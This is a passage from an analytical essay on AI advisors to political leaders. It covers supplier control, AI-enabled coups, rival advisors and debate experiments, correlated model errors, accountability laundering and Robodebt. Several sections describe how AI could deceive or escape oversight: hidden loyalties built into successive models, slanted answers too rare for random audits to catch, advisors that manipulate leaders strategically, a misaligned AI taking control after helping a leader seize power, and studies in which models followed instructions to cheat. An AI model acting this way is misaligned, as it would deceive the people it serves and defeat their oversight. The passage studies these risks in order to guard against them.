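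The ruling may not last. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop that former US officials supported the request. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats ordinary licence terms like hostile acts. The court had not announced a decision by late November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in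 three major cases since 2018.

### A leader who needs fewer people

An AI advisor can give a leader more power by replacing people whose cooperation the leader used to need. Most worries about AI advisors are about the opposite risk, that the human will have too little power.

In September 1972, President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe. Nixon had formal authority over the executive branch, but he needed tax officials to search the files, and they refused. An AI with access to those files could have searched them overnight at the request of a single aide, and nobody would have had the chance to refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

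*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about government as a whole. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. AI systems that obey one person would remove that check. Forethought is most concerned about robots that replace soldiers, which go far beyond advice. An advisor can't arrest anyone, but it can do the work that comes before an arrest, such as finding a legal pretext, drafting the orders and predicting which officials will object. The leader would then need hardly anyone to help make the plan, though they would still need a few people to carry it out.

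Exclusive access makes this more dangerous. Forethought argues that if everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep one another in check. But companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release those with the strongest military or hacking abilities. A head of state could demand early access on grounds of national security, and a company executive could simply take it. A president with sole access to a superhuman AI political strategist could use it to look for weak points in the constitution, while the opposition and the courts had to defend the constitution with older models.

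Forethought also describes secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. The head of an AI company might order its internal AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into later ones. By the time a government tested a model, the loyalty could be several generations old. Such an advisor might give honest advice for years and mislead a president only when the interests of the person it secretly served were at stake, for example by advising against an investigation of the company.

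In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be hard to tamper with a prominent AI unnoticed, because doing so would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Better detection methods may make up for some of this, but only if auditors have AI as good as the company's and enough access to look inside the model. Forethought also suggests that if developers had failed to align the AI, it might help a leader seize power and then take control itself.

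Giving a leader more control can have benefits. Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees against serfdom, and elected governments complain that civil servants block policies voters chose. An AI that helped a new minister overcome that resistance might make the government more democratic. But the same advisor would help with both a lawful reform and a search for opponents' tax records, unless its rules distinguished between them. Even if a leader fully understood and directed an AI advisor and was free to dismiss it, citizens would still have reason to worry, because the objections to a benevolent dictator would apply to the leader.

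### Remedies pull in different directions

Measures that protect a leader from the supplier often remove a restraint on the leader. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Remedy | Limits the supplier | Limits the leader | Helps with an AI that has its own aims | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-built model | Strongly | No, adds to the leader's power | No | Money, scarce staff and probably worse advice |
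| Downloadable weights | Prevents withdrawal and forced updates | No, the leader can remove safeguards | Makes study easier | Any slant from training remains |
| Published behaviour rules | Somewhat | Somewhat | Slightly | Shows people how to get round the rules |
| Outside audit | Somewhat | If auditors report to the legislature | Somewhat | Delay and access to secrets |
| Equal access for legislature and opposition | Slightly | Strongly | Slightly | Leaks |
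| Ability to change supplier | Strongly | No, the leader can punish refusals | If the new model differs | Paying for systems in reserve |

When a state builds its own model, the government becomes the supplier. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) mentions a model that the French government produced to help Parliament consider amendments. The model probably saves a lot of tedious work, but the government also writes the instructions for an advisor to the legislature, which is supposed to check the government. The French model was adapted from one made by the American company Meta, so a national model can still depend on a foreign supplier. Forethought recommends avoiding a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary.

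Governments can also download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computers. Nobody can then switch it off from abroad or update it without permission, but the model still has whatever its developers trained into it. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, and some members of the US Congress consider Chinese AI a security risk and want to keep it out of federal agencies. Their concern makes more sense for a cabinet's advisor than for software that sorts restaurant orders, because slanted advice on Taiwan would be hard to detect.

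Publishing an AI's rules lets outsiders notice a bad one, but xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions for nearly two months when the "MechaHitler" posts appeared. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published rules are the ones in use. Auditors could check that, but rare behaviour would still be hard to find. If an advisor gives slanted answers to one question in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 questions, and the auditors would still have to recognise the slant. A secret loyalty that affects advice only when a particular company is under investigation might never show up in random tests. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the answers.

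Changing supplier is possible but slow. In early March 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. About a week after that period ended, roughly 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. In October, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a Palantir executive's claim that the change had no operational impact. Palantir supplies the military software that had used Claude, so he would probably have said this even if the change had caused problems.

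The replacements include Grok, so the Pentagon is free of one company's written limits but now uses a model whose answers another company can shape. Smaller governments would have less choice. Some staff were also worse off. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which didn't allow agents. If the secure system is that much worse, officials will be tempted to use their own subscriptions, and the government will know even less about where its advice comes from.

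Equal access is the best protection against a leader with a private superhuman advisor. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, after disputes with Nixon over spending, so that it wouldn't have to depend on the president's budget figures. A legislature could similarly require that it and the opposition get any model the cabinet uses, on the same day and with the same computing power. They could then ask the model what a cabinet brief on pensions, for example, had left out. Sharing the model doesn't require sharing secret files, but without those files the opposition couldn't check advice on war, where a leader's exclusive access is most dangerous. A small legislative committee with security clearance could have both the model and the files, at some risk of leaks.

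Schneier and Sanders would spread control further. They argue that democracies should use AI to empower individuals rather than to automate a central authority's decisions. They are comfortable with judges choosing their own AI tools, but not with one big technology company's product dominating the courts. An AI under a legislator's own control could help turn that legislator's principles into a bill without lobbyists, while one that encoded the party leadership's positions would give the leadership more power. But 400 legislators who choose freely may all choose the same popular model. Its supplier would then have as much influence as if the government had bought it for everyone, and if the model had aims of its own, it would give the cabinet and the opposition the same bad advice.

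## Can competing advisors keep the leader in charge?

A leader who relies on one advisor has little to check its advice against. An old remedy is to have advisors with different views argue in front of the leader, who then decides. With AI advisors, success depends on whether they make different mistakes and whether the leader can tell which has the better argument.

### Multiple advocacy

The best-known version of the remedy is the "multiple advocacy" that Alexander George proposed in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). George, an American political scientist, started from the fact that officials in any large government disagree. A president can suppress the disagreement, or let officials bargain until those with the most allies win. George wanted the president to turn it into an orderly debate instead, which involved three tasks:

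- Find an advocate for every option worth considering.
- Make up for differences in the advocates' resources, such as staff, information, debating skill and access to the president.
- Look out for breakdowns in the process and fix them before they affect the decision.

A neutral manager, whom George called the custodian, runs the debate. In the White House this would normally be the national security advisor. The advocates also need time, so George noted that the method is hardest to use in a fast-moving crisis, just when the president most needs to hear several sides. He had little faith in the simpler alternative, a devil's advocate who argues against a plan because the role requires it. Officials had played that part over Vietnam, and their colleagues had got used to listening to them and then continuing as before.

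Vietnam also provides the standard examples of success and failure. Burke and Greenstein (1989), in *How Presidents Test Reality*, compared two decisions about whether to fight there. In 1954 communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and some of President Eisenhower's advisors wanted to intervene. Eisenhower deliberately brought together people with different viewpoints to "listen to them debate", and he did not intervene. In 1965 President Johnson feared that South Vietnam's government would collapse, and he sent large numbers of American troops into the war. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, quotes a memorandum in which John McCone, then head of the CIA, wrote that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". Some advisors still objected, but Johnson's manner discouraged open argument.

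The comparison doesn't prove that the debate made the difference. Congress was reluctant in 1954 to let the United States intervene alone, and by 1965 thousands of American military advisers were already in the country. Eisenhower had also commanded the Allied armies in Europe. When his generals disagreed, he could judge their arguments as a fellow expert, which no president could do with a superhuman AI.

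Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, a reply to George, objected that George had described the manager's job carefully but had paid little attention to how anyone would get the power to do it. Choosing between advisors also raises one's standing and lowers another's, so presidents hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake. Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studied four foreign policy issues from President Carter's first two years, when the White House came close to George's model. The method did not produce several options when the advisors broadly agreed, and Moens thought the manager should then join the argument. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which George co-wrote thirty years after his proposal, concluded that these practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that presidents had used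 them too unevenly to judge them easily.

AI advisors would remove some of these problems. A government can give each rival the same files and computing power, and an AI doesn't resign or brief the newspapers when the president rejects its plan. The rivals can also write their arguments in minutes, though the president still needs time to read them. But the problem that Moens found may get worse, because AI advisors can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Having many advisors doesn't solve this by itself. The UAE Cabinet's 32 AI advisors, for example, are specialists, so they are not rivals unless someone has them argue about the same question.

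### When rivals reveal the truth

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a model of when self-interested rivals will inform a decision-maker who knows less than they do. The advisors in the model can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a president is deciding whether to close a shipyard, and one AI advisor represents the finance ministry while another represents the shipyard's town. If the president is about to make a mistake, it will hurt one of the two sides, and that side's advisor has a reason to produce the evidence that would prevent it, so the president doesn't have to guess what either side is hiding.

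Competing advisors can keep the president in charge only if the president understands the evidence and every possible mistake would hurt one of the sides. If two AI companies supply the advisors and both would gain from an electricity subsidy for data centres, neither advisor has a reason to mention the subsidy's cost.

Often the leader can't verify the advice. In the earlier flood-budget example, an advisor known to favor overspending by 10 million dollars could tell the president nothing more precise than "low" or "high". Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second advisor to this kind of model in 2001. If both advisors want to overspend, the president does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. If one wants to overspend and the other to underspend, consulting both always helps, and if they can also rebut each other, the president may learn the exact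 figure.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a president with several things to decide can do better still. Suppose one advisor exaggerates the need for flood defences but has no bias about roads, while the other exaggerates the need for roads but has no bias about flood defences. If both know the right figures, the president can learn them by asking the first advisor about roads and the second about flood defences. Neither has any reason to mislead the president on the subject it is asked about, however strong its bias on the other.

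These results assume that the president knows which way each advisor leans, and that the advisors don't collude. Human advisors have to exchange messages to collude, which risks exposure, but two copies of one AI model could give the same false figure without any contact, because they process the question in the same way. The president could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

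### Debates between AI models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so a dispute too large for the judge to follow should narrow to one small claim that the judge can check. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

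In many debate experiments from 2023 and 2024, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges in these experiments were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single advisor, human or AI, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes with a single human advisor happened because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence. When there was no hidden text, judges were not reliably more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

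Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AIs. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one AI, which argued for the right answer half the time. The single AI had more influence than these averages suggest. Participants who started out right switched to the wrong answer in about half of the sessions where the AI argued for it, and those who started out wrong switched to the right answer in three-quarters of the sessions where the AI argued for that.

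In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so debate corrected some misconceptions but left people only a little more accurate than chance. The judges who were most confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

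When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate judgments in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% for individuals to 65.3% for groups. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. A cabinet could copy this by having each minister write down a verdict on the AIs' debate before anyone speaks.

A president might want another AI to judge between the advisors, which Carro and colleagues found unreliable. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. When several copies of one model judged together, a copy in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer.

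*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains some of the mixed results with AI judges. On coding and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. One good criticism of a plan may therefore help a busy president nearly as much as a full debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average when two advisors worked through their disagreement together than when they argued against each other, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

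The truth seems to have some advantage in these debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already favoured, which helps the truth when those positions are correct. But the experiments with people guaranteed that one of the two answers was correct and that a debater defended it. A president who hears two AIs argue over two pension reforms has no such guarantee, since both reforms could be bad.

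### Deception chess

A harder test is to hide which advisors are honest and make the leader act on their advice. Volunteers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, tried this with chess in 2023. In each game, a player with three stronger advisors faced a computer. Two of the advisors were secretly trying to make the player lose.

The player won the first game but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest advisor. The liars, who were not much better at chess than the player, had suggested mostly good moves at first to earn trust. One of them argued the player out of a risky move that the honest advisor had recommended. Later the honest advisor proposed a sacrifice to reach a winning position, but the player found it suspicious and chose another move.

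In the second game, the player was a beginner, the advisors were far stronger, and time ran short. A liar suggested capturing a rook, and the honest advisor insisted this was a horrible blunder. The player took the rook, lost the queen on the next move and later lost the game. The advisors could discuss very little beyond the next move or two with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. This made it harder for the honest advisor to show that honest suggestions were better than the liars'.

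The organiser ran only two games, too few to prove much. But they fit George's point about time, and they suggest that the gap in ability matters more than skill at spotting liars. The first player won without knowing whom to trust, because they could judge many of the moves directly.

### Three advisors, one mistake

Honest advisors can still be wrong together. Suppose three AI advisors each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the leader follows the majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong on 2.7% of questions (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three on 0.1% (0.1³), so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

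Now suppose the advisors are partly alike. They share a single answer on 60% of questions, with the usual 10% chance that it is wrong, and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong on 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% = 7.1% of questions. The table also shows how often unanimous advice is wrong, and how often at least one rival contradicts the first advisor when it is wrong.

| | Majority wrong | Unanimous advice wrong | First advisor's mistakes that a rival contradicts |
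|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.8% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Shared answer on 60% of questions | 7.1% | 6.8% | 40% |
| Identical advisors | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If the first advisor makes three mistakes in a week's thirty recommendations, independent rivals will usually expose all three, while partly similar rivals will expose about one. The president will also hear the partly similar advisors agree more often, but their agreement will be much weaker evidence that they are right. Adding more of them barely helps, because even a hundred would still be wrong together on 6% of questions.

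The middle row assumes an error correlation of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.6 on most of the data sets when different small models made rough numerical estimates, compared with about 0.9 for two attempts by the same model. Asking a different model therefore helps more than asking the same one again, but less than asking an advisor whose errors are unrelated.

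*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasting, which is closer to what a president would ask of an advisor. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters who sensibly call an event unlikely will both be wrong if it happens. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the weaker models correlated with each other at 0.90. A government looking for a pair with such a low correlation would have to test its own advisors on the kinds of questions it asks.

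More capable advisors may be worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The models in that study are old, but results from 2026 support the same conclusion.

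A vote among advisors can even reject a right answer that one of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A leader who heard the dissenting model's reasons might have done better than the vote, if the leader could understand them.

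Sometimes every advisor gets the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. No debate, vote or choice among the models' answers could have helped on those problems. There were only 17 of them, but that was more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. A government that checked only how often pairs of its advisors were wrong together could therefore underestimate how often all of them will be wrong.

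### A second opinion

In October 2026, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson told a South Korean journalist that when a question has no obvious answer, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, just as she asks people from different academic backgrounds about a hard problem (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She also thinks a powerful leader needs to be part of a network that holds that power to account, whatever tools the leader uses.

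Models from different countries don't necessarily make different mistakes. Chen's 67 models included several leading Chinese ones, and they failed on the 17 problems too. But where national interests are at stake, an American and a Chinese model might have opposite biases, which Krishna and Morgan's result suggests is useful. If the two models agreed on a fact about Taiwan that was awkward for both governments, a president would have good reason to believe it. The president would have to be careful about what the question revealed, because sensitive uses raise the risk of espionage, as Bryson notes.

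The main advisor may adjust its advice to cancel out a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that can predict what the leader's personal AI will recommend. Suppose a president and the president's personal AI both favour a flood budget of $50 million, while the main advisor wants $60 million. The president sets the budget by averaging the advice received with the president's own view. If the president never asks the personal AI, the main advisor can get $60 million by recommending $70 million. If the president always asks it, the main advisor can recommend $80 million and still get $60 million.

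The official advisor has more trouble if it doesn't know whether the president will seek a second opinion. If the chances are even, its best recommendation is about 73 million, and the budget ends up at either 61.5 or 57.7 million. A leader could therefore weaken a manipulative advisor by seeking second opinions at irregular times, or from a source the advisor can't predict. But this would also hamper an honest advisor that was correcting for a bad chatbot. The leader in the model is also rather naive, since a real president might ask why the official figure was so high.

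Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who makes forecasts. When recommendations from an official AI and a personal AI were both on screen, people's final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to the official AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first guess. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance, so no real AI took part. When people had to type a ten-character code to see the personal AI's advice, 20 of the 69 never saw it in ten rounds. If that is enough to put people off, a president who has to ask an aide to find a second system and clear the question with security will rarely bother, so the president should receive both systems' advice at the same time.

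### What the leader still has to judge

If rival advisors make different mistakes, a busy leader can use their disagreements to decide which recommendations to read closely. This helps even if the leader can't tell which advisor is right, because the leader can delay the decision, ask for more evidence or choose a course that is easy to reverse.

Competing advisors can also leave the choice of aims to humans. In the health minister's case, one AI could draft the best plan for saving lives and another the best plan for keeping everyone within half an hour of emergency care, using the same forecasts. The minister doesn't need to know more than either AI to choose between the plans, because the choice depends on what the public wants. A single advisor might have made that choice while writing the brief, perhaps without the minister noticing. Two copies of one model could write the two plans,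 since they would have different instructions, but any mistake in the shared forecasts would appear in both.

Competition helps least when the dispute is about facts and the leader can't follow the arguments. Suppose two superhuman advisors disagree about whether a large bank will fail without a rescue. The president can ask them to find a prediction they disagree on that an official can check by Friday, such as how much money customers will withdraw this week. If they can't find one, the president can only choose which advisor to trust, and the deception chess games suggest that people are not very good at that.

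Somebody also has to choose which AIs take part, what files they see and what question they debate. George gave this job to an official whom the president could question and dismiss. Giving it to an AI would save the president time, but the president would again depend on a single advisor, this time to choose the questions and advocates.

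## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice?

A minister accepts an AI advisor's recommendation to inspect old road bridges every three years instead of every year. Eighteen months later, a bridge with a cracked beam collapses. Legally, the minister made the decision, and Albania's Constitutional Court has declared that using AI cannot transfer accountability. But people can still use advice or a procedure to move blame for a decision away from the person who made it, which is called accountability laundering.

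### How blame moves

The minister could try to avoid blame by telling parliament that the AI recommended the change and had an excellent record. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes this as using the computer as a scapegoat, and adds a subtler version. If the supplier promises that at most 5% of the AI's forecasts will be wrong, people may treat the collapse as part of an unavoidable 5%, even though somebody decided that this error rate was acceptable for bridges.

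Blame can also fall on someone with very little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. In 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a key water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set it off. Early news reports mainly blamed human error.

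In the bridge case, the crumple zone might be an engineer who had four minutes to check the AI's inspection plan. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a similar example, a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous prescription. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds a legal reason that blame falls on the nearest human, who is often the easiest person to sue.

Sometimes nobody can answer for a decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies calls a system an "accountability sink" if it delegates decisions to a rule book or standard procedure, so that people can't find the source of a mistake. According to a passage quoted on the book website A Working Library, such a system has to keep the people it affects from changing how it works through their reactions. A driver who reported the cracked beam might get a letter explaining that inspections follow an approved schedule.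 The clerk who sent it can't change the schedule, and the person who approved the schedule never hears about the crack.

A leader can also set up the advice to get the answer they want. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself, but she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will abolish it. When people complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and his co-authors call this agency laundering, and say that someone does it when they:

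- are morally responsible for some matter
- give another person, process or thing a part in causing the result
- suggest that this other party is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job
- thereby obscure how far they caused the result themselves
- and so fail to account for it properly.

The president who has an aide instruct the AI to support a subsidy for data centres, and then cites its recommendation as independent, meets all five conditions for laundering. Relying on AI isn't laundering if the leader is open about their own part, as when a minister says, "I set the cost limit, the AI found this plan, and I accepted the risk."

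### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is one of the best-documented failures of an automated procedure in government. It shows how blame shifts among people when a decision is automated. But it used a simple algorithm that anyone could work through on paper, so we can't learn from it how good superhuman advice would be or how leaders would treat it.

The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on the earnings recipients reported each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures. The government spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

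Suppose a student earns nothing while on benefits from July to December, then leaves benefits and earns $26,000 from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight, the student seems to owe $300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $3,900 in total. The student actually owes nothing, but has to find old payslips to prove it.

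Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the later royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The scheme saved $406 million, far less than the planned $4.7 billion, according to InQld (2023).

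The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, then investigated how it had happened. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the Goulburn Post reported, and she criticised both ministers and officials.

Scott Morrison, later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 as social services minister. Officials had told him a few weeks earlier that the plan would need new legislation, but the version that went to Cabinet omitted that warning. The commission faulted him for not finding out why. It found that he had failed in his responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed, as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The commission also rejected as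 untrue his evidence that officials had described income averaging to him as an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

Stuart Robert, a later minister, defended the scheme in public with figures on its accuracy "which he knew could not be right". He argued that cabinet ministers have to support government policy, and the commission answered that nothing compels them to make statements they know are false. Robert said he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

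The report's preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far officials would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and the "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Officials and ministers had repeatedly claimed that the method of calculating debts had not changed. They deflected blame more by appealing to supposedly normal practice than by pointing to the computer, which suggests that a government doesn't need impressive technology to avoid accountability.

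In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of $1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and victims sought more compensation. In June 2026 a court approved Australia's largest class action settlement, which brought the total cost to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament exempted the new payments from tax. Taxpayers, including the people who had received the false debts, paid for all this. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation into the conduct of six people whom the royal commission had referred, appeared in March, more than ten years after the scheme began.

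Robodebt's central mistake was obvious to anyone who knew how students and casual workers earn money, so its ministers had a poor excuse for missing it. A minister would have a much better excuse for missing a mistake by a superhuman advisor. But Morrison could have asked what had happened to the legal warning without understanding the algorithm, and a minister with an AI advisor could likewise ask why a drawback listed in one draft is missing from the next.

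### Vague goals and clean hands

People behave less honestly when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn a little more by lying.

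When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write a rule telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. The figure dropped to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which didn't require them to spell out a lie.

Machines also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When participants wrote instructions to cheat as much as possible, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% in a tax game and 95% in the die game. Strongly worded bans on the specific kind of cheating reduced it most, while general reminders about honesty had less effect. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often.

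A minister who tells an AI to "find four billion dollars of savings in welfare" is somewhat like a participant setting the dial. The AI may design an unlawful scheme that the minister never asked for. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants could gain only a few cents, and a minister sees the plan before it takes effect. It fits best when the minister prefers not to look closely at the plan. Relying on human officials to refuse to carry out such a scheme is also risky, since many of them went along with Robodebt.

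How a leader gives instructions seems to matter more than whether a human or a machine receives them. In the die game, people who wrote instructions in plain language asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans, and in the tax game the difference was small. But people who could choose an agent preferred those with a record of dishonest reports, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A leader could similarly choose the AI model that raises the fewest legal objections.

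### When following is the safe choice

Leaders may follow AI advice because they fear blame, even when they have good reason to reject it. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who followed an AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But doctors got no similar protection from giving standard care when the AI had recommended an unusual treatment.

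An AI's correct warning can also make a human mistake look worse. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleeding, compared with half when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both cases.

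Suppose a minister gets three times as much blame for a failure after overriding the AI as for one after following it. The minister has seen evidence that the AI is 60% likely to be wrong about the bridges. If the blame for following a bad recommendation counts as 1, the expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following the AI and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding it. The minister is personally safer following advice that is probably wrong, and would override it only if it were more than 75% likely to be wrong.

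This makes sensible overrides much rarer. To override the 95% advisor in the earlier arithmetic, a leader who cared only about blame would need evidence that is more than 24 times as likely if the leader is right as it is if the advisor is right, instead of eight times. The concerns of one experienced bridge engineer might no longer be enough.

The threefold figure is invented, and no published study measures it for heads of government. Voters might sometimes be harsher on a leader who followed a machine than on one who trusted their own judgment. Blaming the AI may also fail to protect the people involved with it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who blamed an AI system for harm also blamed its developers more. But if a leader believes that following the AI is safer, fear of blame will still affect their decisions, even if that belief is wrong.

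### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the claim that an AI only advises in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described the method in general terms, but said the details were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

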